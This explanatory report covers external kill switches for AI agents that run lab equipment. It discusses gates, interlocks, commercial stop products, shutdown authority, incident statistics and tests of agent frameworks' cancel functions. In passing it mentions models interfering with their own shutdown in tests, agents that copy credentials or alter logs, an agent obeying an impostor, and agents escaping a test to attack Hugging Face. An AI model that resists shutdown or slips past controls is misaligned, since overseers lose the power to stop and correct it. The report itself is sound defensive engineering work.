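# External kill switches for AI agents, and why they cannot recall commands already sent to machines

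## How an agent's command reaches a machine and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with little human involvement. It acts through tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a laboratory instrument. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), these tools distinguish an agent from an ordinary chatbot because they let it take actions rather than only describe them. An external kill switch is a control outside the model and its software that ends the agent's ability to act, whether or not the agent cooperates.

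Laboratories already let agents run equipment unattended. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose and submitted measurements on a chromatography instrument, which separates and identifies chemicals, within limits that a researcher had approved. The agent submitted 13 samples during one stretch of 8 hours and 27 minutes in which no researcher sent it a message.

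Suppose a laboratory agent runs a syringe pump, in which a motor pushes a plunger to deliver at most 10 mL per minute into a heated vessel. The agent sends the command "dispense 20 mL", which takes 120 seconds at full speed. Thirty seconds in, a technician notices that the volume is wrong and presses the kill switch. By then the pump has delivered 5 mL. Whether it delivers the other 15 mL depends on where the kill switch acts along the path from the model to the motor.

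### From the model to the gate

The command begins as text, a short structured request from the model that names a tool and its settings. Nothing in the laboratory has moved yet. Perez stresses that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. This agent program is conventional software that passes instructions and measurements to the model, reads the replies and sends the requests on. It also holds the credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to an account or service.

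A stop at the model prevents new requests but does not cancel earlier ones. OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November 2026 for the company's research jobs, works at this point. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every request for model output carries a job number, and the engine that runs the model checks with a central service whether that job is still authorized. Once someone terminates the job, the engine denies it further output within 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying process may keep running without new output. In 35 seconds, the example pump delivers almost 6 mL. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, but even an instant stop at the model would not affect this dispense, because the pump needs nothing more from the model to finish it.

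Shutting down the agent program ends its loop of request and reply, but the model remains available to other programs, and someone can start the agent program again on another server. The shutdown also does not recall any call the program has already sent. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the pause and cancel functions in agent frameworks, found that even within the software, tools running in their own threads (separate strands of execution) kept working after a cancel wherever the test could produce this situation.

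The program turns the model's request into a tool call, a message in a fixed format to the service that operates the equipment. The agent can use only the operations that the service offers. In *PACE-SIMS* (2026), for example, an agent built on Claude Opus 5 reaches a commercial mass spectrometer only through three such services and cannot invoke any operation they lack. Removing a tool therefore restricts the agent, but the restriction can be bypassed where other routes exist. Perez points out that a program that loses one tool may retry, substitute another or send the task through a different channel.

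A gate is a component that can refuse an agent's action before it reaches a service or device, and it is effective if every route runs through it. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a gate in front of an ion-trap apparatus, where a filter receives every call from the agent and checks its authorization before the call reaches the hardware server. This protection does not rely on the agent's cooperation. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. Its restriction applies to any script or tool server, including one that opens its own connection, and changing the agent's code cannot remove it.

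Gates refuse commands in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues logged 12 automatic refusals in the first 52 minutes of their campaign. In one case, the agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had enabled it to act.

The gate is the natural place for a kill switch. In the system described in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), every authorization includes a check of the switch, so a stop takes effect on the agent's next action without waiting for a credential to expire. But blocking the next action does not stop the pump, because the gate passed the dispense command half a minute earlier.

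### From the gate to the vessel

An in-flight command is one that has left the agent but has not finished taking effect. It spends most of that time off the network, which the message crosses in a fraction of a second. Unplugging the network cable after that blocks new commands, but it also blocks any stop command that would have used the same cable. If the machine is pumping liquid, for example, unplugging it may also cut off the readings that show a technician how much has gone in.

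At the device, the command may have to wait in a queue. Liu and colleagues run a small service on the computer that controls their instrument, with a first-in, first-out queue and a list of approved methods. Refusing new submissions doesn't remove jobs already in such a queue, so the builder of a switch must also provide a way to empty it. These waiting jobs are the easiest in-flight commands to stop, since nothing physical has happened yet. The service also manages claims on the instrument, which work much like leases. A lease is a time-limited, renewable right to use a device, often exclusively, and the holder typically keeps it active by sending regular "heartbeat" messages.

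In the example, the queue was empty, so the command went straight to the controller, the small computer inside the pump that converts "20 mL at 10 mL per minute" into motor steps. If the manufacturer provides a stop command, the technician can send one, but it has to arrive and take effect like the first command. The plunger then halts at whatever volume it has reached. The controller drives the actuator, the part that moves, which here is the motor and its plunger. An emergency stop on the pump itself acts on the actuator and needs neither the agent's software nor the network.

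The path ends with liquid in a hot vessel. A stop cannot remove the 5 mL already there, but someone may be able to offset it with a new action, perhaps by cooling the contents, if the chemistry allows.

An interlock is another kind of protection, and it works without anyone pressing anything. It prevents an action, whoever sent the command, unless a stated physical condition holds. For example, the pump's motor might run only while a sensor reads the vessel below a set temperature. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) reports on an agent that controls a machine for coating surfaces with very thin layers. Commands from the agent and from the operators' panels pass through the same interlocks, so the agent cannot do anything that the interlocks would refuse a person at a panel. Some interlocks protect people more directly. The platform in *La Agente Óptima*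 (2026) rejects setup requests while a person is holding the robot's work area for maintenance.

Interlocks catch only the conditions that someone thought to specify. The coating machine's safety layer constrains the machine but contains no model of the deposition process, and the pump's would be similar. It would let the pump add twenty millilitres, even if that was the wrong amount, as long as the vessel was at a permitted temperature.

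Stopping the motor may not be enough either. The aim is a safe state, in which people can leave the machine without harm following, and a machine that is off is not always in a safe state. Perez's standard example is the process plant. A reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or still reacting, and an operator who cuts the power or closes a valve without accounting for this can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a set order. On a laboratory bench, stopping the pump leaves the heater on, while cutting power to the whole bench turns off the heater but also any stirrer or cooling circuit on the same supply.

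### Perez's six sites

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent. The list is schematic, and its order is not a shutdown sequence. In the table, "deployer" means the organisation that puts the agent to use.

| Where the halt acts | What it achieves | What it leaves | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No further output | Instructions already issued may still run | Model provider |
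| Interfaces to tools and services | The program loses a tool | The program may retry, substitute or reroute | Deployer |
| The agent program's server | The program stops | Someone can start the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program runs on, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The processors | No access to computing hardware | Chips already in use, because export controls govern buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
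| The power supply | The equipment loses electricity | Effects elsewhere continue, and logs may be corrupted | Utility or data centre |

Perez marks a "blind spot" below the six sites for effects that the agent has already produced outside its own computing environment, such as sent messages, placed orders and altered records. No interruption at any site undoes these effects. Perez summarizes the problem as "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain."

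The pump command falls in that blind spot. If the plunger is 30 seconds into its stroke, a stop at any of the first five points in the table still leaves 20 mL in the vessel. The sixth has the same result unless the pump shares a power supply with the computers. Perez drew up the list for agentic systems in general, where the effects are mostly digital, so it leaves out the queue, controller and motor of a physical machine. Only a stop at one of those points can still change what happens to the remaining 15 mL.

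In Perez's general case, several firms each control part of the system and none can stop all of it. A laboratory that runs its own gate and owns its own pump has more control. It cannot control the model provider's servers, but it hardly needs to in order to stop the pump.

### What the switch does, and the one thing it cannot do

An external kill switch for an agent that operates machines must do three things. It must block every later action at the gate. It must revoke the agent's credentials before they expire, so that keys the agent has copied or passed on also stop working. It must also release the agent's leases, because otherwise a technician who needs the pump may find it reserved for an agent that can no longer use it.

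An external kill switch cannot recall a command that the machine is already carrying out. Liu and colleagues say this of their own system. Their emergency stop revokes the agent's permission to act, refuses later submissions and pauses the background process that wakes the agent when results arrive, until someone deliberately releases the stop. It does not interrupt an injection that the instrument already controls. Letting the injection finish is probably right for a single chromatography measurement, but the same rule applied to the pump would let another 15 mL run into a heated vessel. The rest of the safety design has to limit this residual effect, which is everything that still happens after someone presses the switch.

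### Other things that go by the same name

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) uses "external AI kill switch" in nearly the opposite sense, for text placed in the agent's surroundings, such as on a web page, that is meant to make the agent halt when it reads it. The switch is external in the sense that the defender needs no access to the model or the software that serves it, but it works only if the agent responds to the text by stopping.

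Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, measures how often that works. It runs web agents on 550 harmful prompts and plants the text on the second page each agent visits, so every agent that has not already refused the task encounters it. Even with this advantage, agents halted only some of the time, and how often depended heavily on the underlying model. All four kinds of text also halted some agents doing legitimate work. A website owner may have no better way to stop a stranger's agent, but a pump's owner can put a gate in front of the pump and need not rely on the agent to comply.

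In politics, "kill switch" usually means that a developer shuts down a whole model. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July, would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down entirely. A full shutdown affects every customer at once, and the bill would have the government weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. For the pump, such a shutdown is a halt at the model. The pump receives no new commands but runs the old one to the end.

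Some commercial products come closer to a kill switch in the sense used here. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. That covers the first two duties, which are enough for an agent that works only with data, but an agent that has reserved a pump also needs the third.

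## Placing the switch outside the agent and deciding who may press it

Telling an agent to stop is the simplest way to stop it, but it is a weak safety control because it relies on the component that may have gone wrong. The technician at the syringe pump could type "stop dispensing" into the window that started the work, and the agent would probably comply. In tests, however, models have interfered with their own shutdown. Perez cautions that these tests used artificial situations and show only that such behaviour is possible. In realistic settings, agents more often drift from their task through a series of steps that each look sensible. In both cases, an instruction to stop, however firmly worded, is just more text for the model to process.

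A stop inside the agent program is somewhat better because it does not depend on the model. But if the stop function runs in the same process as the agent's tools and under the same account, one crash can disable both, and an agent that can edit files may be able to change the function. The pause and cancel functions built into agent frameworks can have this weakness too. A control outside the program avoids it. Perez notes that the model can act only through the program, so someone can halt a resisting model by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

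The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC tells organisations to learn what safeguards a model already has and to add others where they could not tolerate the consequences of a failure. The NCSC also says they should run every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls what the agent can communicate with, and should always be able to "pull the plug" at once.

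### Conditions for a switch that holds

Whether a kill switch works depends mostly on where it is placed. Every path to an effect must pass through the gate, a condition that engineers call complete mediation. The pump might also accept commands through a USB port or the manufacturer's phone app, and an agent that can reach either one can bypass the gate. A list of the agent's tools will not reveal such a path, so it is better to list every connection the pump accepts and close those that the agent could use without passing through the gate. Schedulers should be checked in the same way, because an agent that can add a task to one may leave behind commands that run later under another account.

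The agent's account must have no power over the switch. An engineer can easily break this rule by accident by running the agent under their own account. The agent then has all the engineer's rights, perhaps including the right to release a stop, and disabling the account also locks out the engineer. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security, counts a separate identity for the agent among the controls that the NCSC's advice implies. Separate administrators also help, because someone under pressure to finish an experiment should not be the only person who can change the gate's rules.

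The switch also belongs on a separate machine, or at least in a separate trust domain, meaning a group of components with its own administrators and protections. If the gate runs on the agent's computer, anyone who gains full control of that computer controls both the agent and the gate. Even separate equipment can be vulnerable. Perez describes malware, later named Triton, that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A laboratory should therefore ask who can reprogram the gate, and from which computers.

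A halt must survive a restart. Many servers run a supervisor program that automatically relaunches failed software, so an agent that has only been terminated may be running again within seconds. The gate should record the stop in permanent storage, read that record whenever it starts up, and keep the stop in force until an authorized person releases it.

The last condition applies when the gate must check with a central service whether a stop is in force, because that service will sometimes be unreachable. Letting commands through during an outage would allow anyone who can cut the connection to disable the switch, while blocking them means that every network fault interrupts legitimate work. For an agent that operates machines, blocking is the better default. Process plants commonly make a similar choice, and Perez describes safety systems in which a loss of power or signal drives the process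 toward its safe state. The block should apply only to the agent, so that a technician can still turn off the heater during a network fault.

Refusal by default in this sense is easy to confuse with a restrictive permission policy. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolation, allows nothing until a policy grants it, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. A gate with an equally strict policy could still pass every approved command after losing contact with its switch, so the builder has to decide separately what the gate does when contact is lost.

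### Gateways, identity providers, endpoints and separate hardware

Products on the market place the stop in four main positions.

| Placement | What a stop there reaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway: a server that agents' traffic passes through | Every request sent through it, from any computer | Direct connections that avoid it |
| Identity provider: a service that issues and checks digital identities | Every service that relies on the provider, including services outside the building | Devices that check no identity, and keys that work without a fresh check |
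| Endpoint software: a security program on the agent's computer | The agent program and its network access | Computers without the software, and copies of the agent elsewhere |
| Separate hardware in the agent's server | The agent's traffic, even if the server's own software is compromised | Agents on servers without that hardware |

The security company CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of a product called Falcon Guardian. When an authorized administrator triggers it, the product stops the agent, keeps it from relaunching on a chosen computer or group of computers, cuts off its access to the company network and logs each action. CrowdStrike promises to terminate an agent "where it runs", but its announcement describes the stop as acting "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", so at launch it worked on the agent's traffic and could not yet terminate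 the program on its own computer. The gateway was also new, as NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* had listed it among the parts missing when the company introduced Guardian in September.

SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike favors the endpoint because an agent reasons, plans and runs code there. That is only partly true when the agent's model runs on a provider's servers. A stronger argument is that endpoint software can find agents that staff have installed without approval, which may have no registered identity to disable and may never use the gateway. SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* says that Falcon Guardian inventories both known and unapproved agents on Windows and macOS. It could therefore find an unapproved agent on a laboratory's Windows desktop, but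 it would not run on the small controller inside the pump.

NVIDIA's Sentry, announced in September 2026, is the clearest example of a separate trust domain. It runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, which handles a server's network traffic independently of the main processor. According to NVIDIA (2026), this unit sits on the server's only path to the model. Sentry decrypts the agent's requests there and checks them against rules. It also inspects the memory of the agent's runtime environment, so it does not rely on the agent to report its own behaviour. If the agent tries to cross the boundary that its software sets, Sentry can quarantine and stop it, within milliseconds according to NVIDIA.

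That meets the condition of separation better than a gateway or endpoint program that shares a machine with the agent. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry belongs to a reference design and requires supported hardware, so it cannot cover an agent on an ordinary laboratory computer. Sentry also enforces only boundaries that someone has set in advance, so, like an interlock, it would not catch a wrong volume.

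Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is an example of the identity approach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the platforms that identify, authenticate and manage agents over their working life. Disabling an identity can shut an agent out of many services in one step, although credentials it already holds may keep working for a while. But if the pump obeys any command that arrives over its cable, disabling the identity does not block the agent's commands unless something in front of the pump checks the agent's identity.

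For a laboratory, the gate in front of the equipment should come first, because the laboratory controls it and it protects the pump from every agent, including copies on computers that nobody knew about. The identity provider is the natural second choice, because it extends the stop to email, cloud storage and other services. Endpoint software and separate hardware help end the agent program itself, which matters most when the agent can do harm beyond the laboratory.

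### Who may press it

Laws often don't say who may press the switch. The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, but Perez finds that the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. Only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey contain any binding requirement to stop. The organisation that runs the agent usually has to write the rule itself.

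Letting only the agent's owner press the switch is dangerous, because someone else may be the one who sees the problem. Perez imagines a kitchen in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account. In a laboratory, it might be a technician from another group who sees liquid going into the wrong vessel on a Saturday night. But some processes become dangerous when an untrained person shuts them down abruptly. California faced this problem after a refinery fire in 2012. Its refinery standard now requires employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

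Authority over an agent's switch can be divided more finely than authority over a refinery's, because blocking new commands is a much milder act than shutting down equipment. Anyone in the room should be able to block the agent at the gate. A trained operator should decide what happens to the hot vessel, and only a named administrator should release the stop. The stop is then easy to trigger and hard to release, which makes sense when a needless stop would lose a sample and a missed one could do much more harm.

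People who are allowed to press a stop button may still not press it. In February 2026 an escalator in a station near Boston trapped a rider by his clothing, and Perez recounts that people passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence that the campaign worked, but a laboratory can easily put up a sign and hold a short drill.

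A stop that is easy to order needs a way to check who is ordering it. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges on his instructions. It had no reliable way to check who was writing, so it is better to send stop orders to the gate, which can require a login that the agent cannot grant or imitate. A physical button beside the pump needs no login, since only someone in the room can reach it.

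Much of the damage in that case came from what the agent did besides stopping. A stop order should therefore do nothing except stop the agent. Deleting data, transferring rights and releasing the stop should each require stronger proof of identity. An impostor who can issue a stop order could then interrupt work but not take over the agent.

Someone must also be responsible for each agent. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. In practice, the switch requires at least a list that names an owner for every agent and a deputy who can be reached whenever the agent is running. Parikh's test, in Professional Security, is whether someone can stop the agent immediately, "without a meeting".

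### When to press it, and whether a person should have to

Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raised the best objection to CrowdStrike's product. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Parnes compares a kill switch to a brake and says "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". The hard part is finding the right agent in time.

An attack in July 2026 shows how hard that can be. OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could block the traffic but not control the agents, and OpenAI, which could control them, did not know they were its own. According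 to Professional Security, the NCSC advises organisations to make it as easy as possible for others to see that an agent's activity comes from them.

Perez notes that people also become less vigilant when they watch a process that seldom needs action. Perez cites aviation research in which pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to abandon every one. The NCSC warned in guidance earlier in the year that problems are also harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

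An automatic trigger removes the delay. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a Trust3 AI product that triggers automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold, and that a person can also trigger by hand. Some evidence suggests that warning signs come early enough to use. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. Whether that is enough depends on how long the steps take, since an agent may need minutes for several steps of paperwork but only a second or two for several pump commands.

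Automatic triggers also fire when nothing is wrong, so the action they set off should be easy to reverse. Blocking the agent's new commands usually is, but cutting power to a heated, stirred reaction is hard to undo, so that decision should stay with a trained person or with protections designed for the equipment. The data that sets off the trigger also needs protection, because an agent may be able to alter its own logs. A scale under the vessel that sends its readings directly to the gate is a better source than the agent's record of how much it has dispensed.

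### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez provides the most systematic evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. For each incident, they recorded what stopped the system or, if nothing did, what could have. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules fixed in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

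In 972 of the incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. A company withdrawing its product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In the 241 incidents with a stop, an institution such as a company, regulator or court was usually responsible. Technical cutoffs inside the system accounted for only 32.

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but did not exist, mostly because no one had the legal authority to impose one. In cases involving physical harm or agentic systems, however, the missing element was usually technical (51 of 64 and 30 of 35 cases, respectively).

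"Technical" here often means that the system could not recognize the danger. One of Perez's examples is a security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall, which Perez coded as lacking real-time hazard detection. This supports Parnes's objection, since a better switch would not have helped unless something had triggered it.

The database held 120 incidents with agentic systems. Something stopped the system in 38 of them, and no stop existed in 35. In the remaining 47, a stop was available but nobody used it. Unused stops were therefore more common than missing ones in these incidents, which makes the rules about who may stop an agent and when at least as important as the hardware.

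These numbers are rough. The database contains only reported incidents, so a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases, and Perez considers the autonomy labels among the least reliable. Of the 30 agentic cases with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots, so the study provides little evidence about laboratory equipment.

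### Would it be better to steer the agent than to kill it?

Some engineers would object that a kill switch is the wrong tool. An agent with narrow permissions can do little damage, and operators can often correct one that goes off course by giving it a new instruction or removing a single tool, which saves the rest of its work. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard list of software risks, recommends the narrowest permissions a task allows and human approval before consequential actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from four other countries, suggests that organisations consider whether they could reduce or eliminate a low-value repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

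Most of this is right, and a laboratory that needs its kill switch every week has set its permissions badly. But permissions prevent only the mistakes that someone foresaw, and nobody foresaw the pump's wrong volume. Perez observes that none of the preventive measures stops a system that is already running. Correcting the agent with a new instruction works only if the agent cooperates, and an agent that is behaving strangely for unknown reasons may not.

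Stopping an agent first also keeps the option of steering it later. A stop at the gate does not erase the model, its notes or its plan, so someone can read the log, narrow the agent's permissions and let it continue. Blycha and colleagues reach a similar position from the law of negligence, arguing that a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures that both limit its authority and allow someone to revoke it.

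The objection is strongest when the agent is doing a job that must not be interrupted. If it adjusts the vessel's temperature every few minutes, blocking the agent leaves the heater at its last setting with nobody adjusting it. A laboratory that gives an agent such a job needs a simple backup controller, or a person on call who can take over, before it can safely press the switch.

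## Blocking every later action

A technician who presses the switch expects the agent to do nothing more. To build or test such a stop, an engineer needs conditions precise enough for a test to fail. In *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan sets out four. They apply to a run, meaning one execution of a task by an agent:

1. While a run waits for a person's approval, none of its gated actions takes place.
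2. An action that the person rejects never takes place.
3. When a run resumes after an interruption, each action takes place at most once.
4. After the software reports that it has cancelled a run, or that the run has timed out, nothing further from that run takes effect.

A gated action is one that must pass the gate, such as dispensing liquid. Khan counts an action as taking place at its commit point, the moment after which the sender can no longer withdraw it. Calculating a volume or asking the gate for permission happens before that point, so a program may keep computing after a stop without breaking the fourth condition. A command that passed its commit point before the stop, such as the half-finished dispense, doesn't break the condition either.

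The conditions only forbid things. A gate that held every request forever would satisfy all four.

None of the frameworks' developers formally promise these conditions. Khan infers them from function names and documentation. The documentation for the framework LangGraph, for example, describes a pause in the whole workflow rather than in one branch. Khan leaves it to developers to decide whether a gap is a bug, but their answer doesn't change what happens after a technician clicks "reject".

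### What six frameworks did

Khan tested six agent frameworks with very small programs. Each program's steps are ordinary functions, and its only "action" is to add a line to a log. The programs use no language model, so the result depends only on the framework. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, then checked the log for when and how many times each action happened.

| Framework | Action requested alongside an approval | Action before a pause, after resuming | Cancelled tool | Tool past its deadline |
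|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Ran during the pause | Ran twice | Finished anyway on a worker thread | Finished anyway |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Ran during the pause | Ran twice | Finished anyway | Finished anyway |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Ran during the pause | Ran once | Finished anyway on a worker thread | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Ran during the pause | Ran once | Finished anyway on a worker thread | Finished anyway |
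| OpenAI Agents SDK | Ran during the pause | Ran once | Finished anyway on a worker thread | Stopped, or the framework refused to set a deadline |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Not tested | Finished anyway on a worker thread | Finished, and only then reported the timeout |

The most serious results are in the first column. An agent can request several tools at once, and the framework runs them in parallel. Suppose the agent asks to raise the heater's temperature, which needs approval, and to dispense 20 mL. The framework suspends the heater request and asks the technician about it, but the pump request runs on its own branch and goes ahead. Rejecting the heater request doesn't undo the dispensing. A faster technician wouldn't help, because the pump request finishes before the framework hands control back to any program that could deliver an answer. In one demonstration, a real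 web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

Khan measured the size of this window on LangGraph, which runs every ready branch in one round before starting the next. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight steps, each with one approval request at a random place. All 577 actions that shared a round with the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later rounds ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch. An engineer who lays out a workflow by hand could therefore keep dangerous actions out of the approval's round, but this doesn't help when the model chooses which tools to call together.

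The doubled actions occur because LangGraph resumes by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning. A step that dispenses 5 mL and then asks for permission to heat would dispense 10 mL in all. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

Khan then ran LangGraph with real models on three tasks chosen because they tend to produce parallel requests. In 215 of 1,200 runs (300 per model), an action took place while the approval was still pending. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's chat model had none. The counts differed because some models made the requests together more often than others, and the framework let the action through every time they did.

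Those rates don't carry over to everyday use. The models are now old, and they mostly took consequential actions one at a time on a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not design. But the task seems to matter more than the model's caution. An instruction like "Start the stirrer and dispense 20 mL" has two independent consequential steps. Given other jobs of that kind, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o issued both steps together in all 500 runs.

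A laboratory could close this gap by making the framework run one tool at a time. With only a few devices on a bench, it might lose little speed. However, cancelled tools could still keep working.

### Why cancelled work keeps running

Python programs often run many tasks on a single thread, switching between them at marked waiting points. Cancelling a task raises an error inside it at its next waiting point, which ends the task. Khan tried tools written this way in three Python frameworks, and they cancelled cleanly in all three.

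Many device drivers block after sending a command. A pump driver, for example, may do nothing else until the pump replies. On a shared thread, that wait would freeze every other task, so frameworks run blocking tools in a separate worker thread. Cancelling ends the task that was waiting for the worker thread, but the thread keeps running because Python has no safe way to kill it from outside. The driver therefore continues to its next command even though the caller sees "cancelled".

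JavaScript has the same problem even without worker threads. A promise is an object that represents the future result of work that has already begun, and the language has no operation for interrupting that work. The usual cancel function only sets a signal, which the running code must check. In Khan's test, LangGraph.js acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still took effect afterwards.

A tool can check for a stop as it works. Khan also tried Temporal, a platform for long-running workflows that records each completed step. It never repeated an action after a restart, but an action still ran while an approval request was open. Its cancellation reached a tool that regularly reported back, but not an otherwise identical tool that didn't. *Agentao* (2026) describes another program for running agents, which likewise passes a cancellation only to tools that support it.

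Separate programs can also keep running after a stop. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, reports pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command started by Joshi's own agent program. The program immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three attempts the command ran to its end and did its work. If the same happened with a pump, the record would show that the dispense had stopped early even though the vessel had received the full amount.

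### A gate that releases each action once

Since a framework can't reliably stop its own tools, Khan's repair moves the decision to SoundGate, a small separate program that must approve every action before it affects the outside world. A short piece of code around each tool, called the wrapper, submits the action to SoundGate and performs it only if the answer is "release". A forgotten worker thread can keep running after a stop, but SoundGate refuses its next action.

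SoundGate identifies each action by its run and by a key that names the action within that run. When the agent tries to dispense 20 mL, the wrapper submits the request to the gate. If dispensing needs approval, the gate holds the request, and nothing reaches the pump unless a person approves it. Approval releases the action once, and the gate blocks the same action if a resumed step submits it again. Rejection is permanent for that action. Once someone stops the run, the gate drops the run's held actions and blocks any later ones.

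The pseudocode below follows SoundGate's order of checks, but its test for a stop also covers sub-agents and whole agents. Each `refuse`, `hold` or `release` ends the procedure.

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if halted(run):                    refuse "stopped"
    if (run, key) in released:         refuse "duplicate"
    if (run, key) in rejected:         refuse "rejected"
    if needs_approval or (run, key) in held:
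        add (run, key) to held
        hold
    add (run, key) to released
    release

decide(run, key, approved):
    if halted(run):                    refuse "stopped"
    if (run, key) not in held:         refuse "nothing to decide"
    remove (run, key) from held
    if approved:
        add (run, key) to released
        release
    add (run, key) to rejected
    refuse "rejected"

stop(target):
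    save target in the halt list
    remove every held action that belongs to target

halted(run):
    true if the halt list names this run, any run that led to it,
    its agent, or "all agents"
    true if the gate cannot read the halt list
```

Only one of these procedures may run at a time, or a stop could arrive between the check and the release. The test for actions already in `held` prevents a double release, which could happen in an early version of SoundGate that lacked the test. If an action awaiting approval was submitted again and marked as needing none, it was released immediately, then released again when the first submission was approved.

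When Khan repeated the 1,200 live-model runs with every action routed through SoundGate, none leaked. The gate also blocked each violation Khan had found in the six frameworks. Khan then used proof-checking software to prove that a model of the gate's decision logic follows the rules.

The gate adds little delay compared with the time a machine takes to do anything. A request and its answer take about 53 microseconds on one computer, or roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds if the gate first saves each decision to disk, which it must do for its refusals to survive a crash. The wrapper is 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool in an existing system that needs one takes more work. In 20 customer-service conversations with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes that the agent submitted. This small sample gives no sign that the gate interferes with ordinary work.

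### What the gate depends on

SoundGate's guarantee depends on complete mediation, and one tool without a wrapper silently breaks that guarantee. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block all network traffic from the tools except traffic to the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error on first use, which is much easier to notice. But network rules don't cover a pump on a USB cable. Linux presents the pump as a file, so the laboratory should also set permissions that let only the gate's account open it.

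The gate can't detect a repeat if the software generates a new key on every attempt, and it blocks the second of two different actions that share a key. Khan suggests computing the key from the action's settings, but a recipe that calls for 5 mL now and another 5 mL in ten minutes would then lose its second dose. Adding the recipe's step number to the key prevents this.

SoundGate holds an action only if the action's wrapper marks it as needing approval. It does not pause the rest of the run, so an unmarked pump command goes through at once even while a heater request waits. This suits sensor readings, which should continue. A laboratory that wants a pending approval request to hold back all its machines must mark every command that moves, heats or dispenses. Keeping that list in the gate is safer than keeping it in the agent's software.

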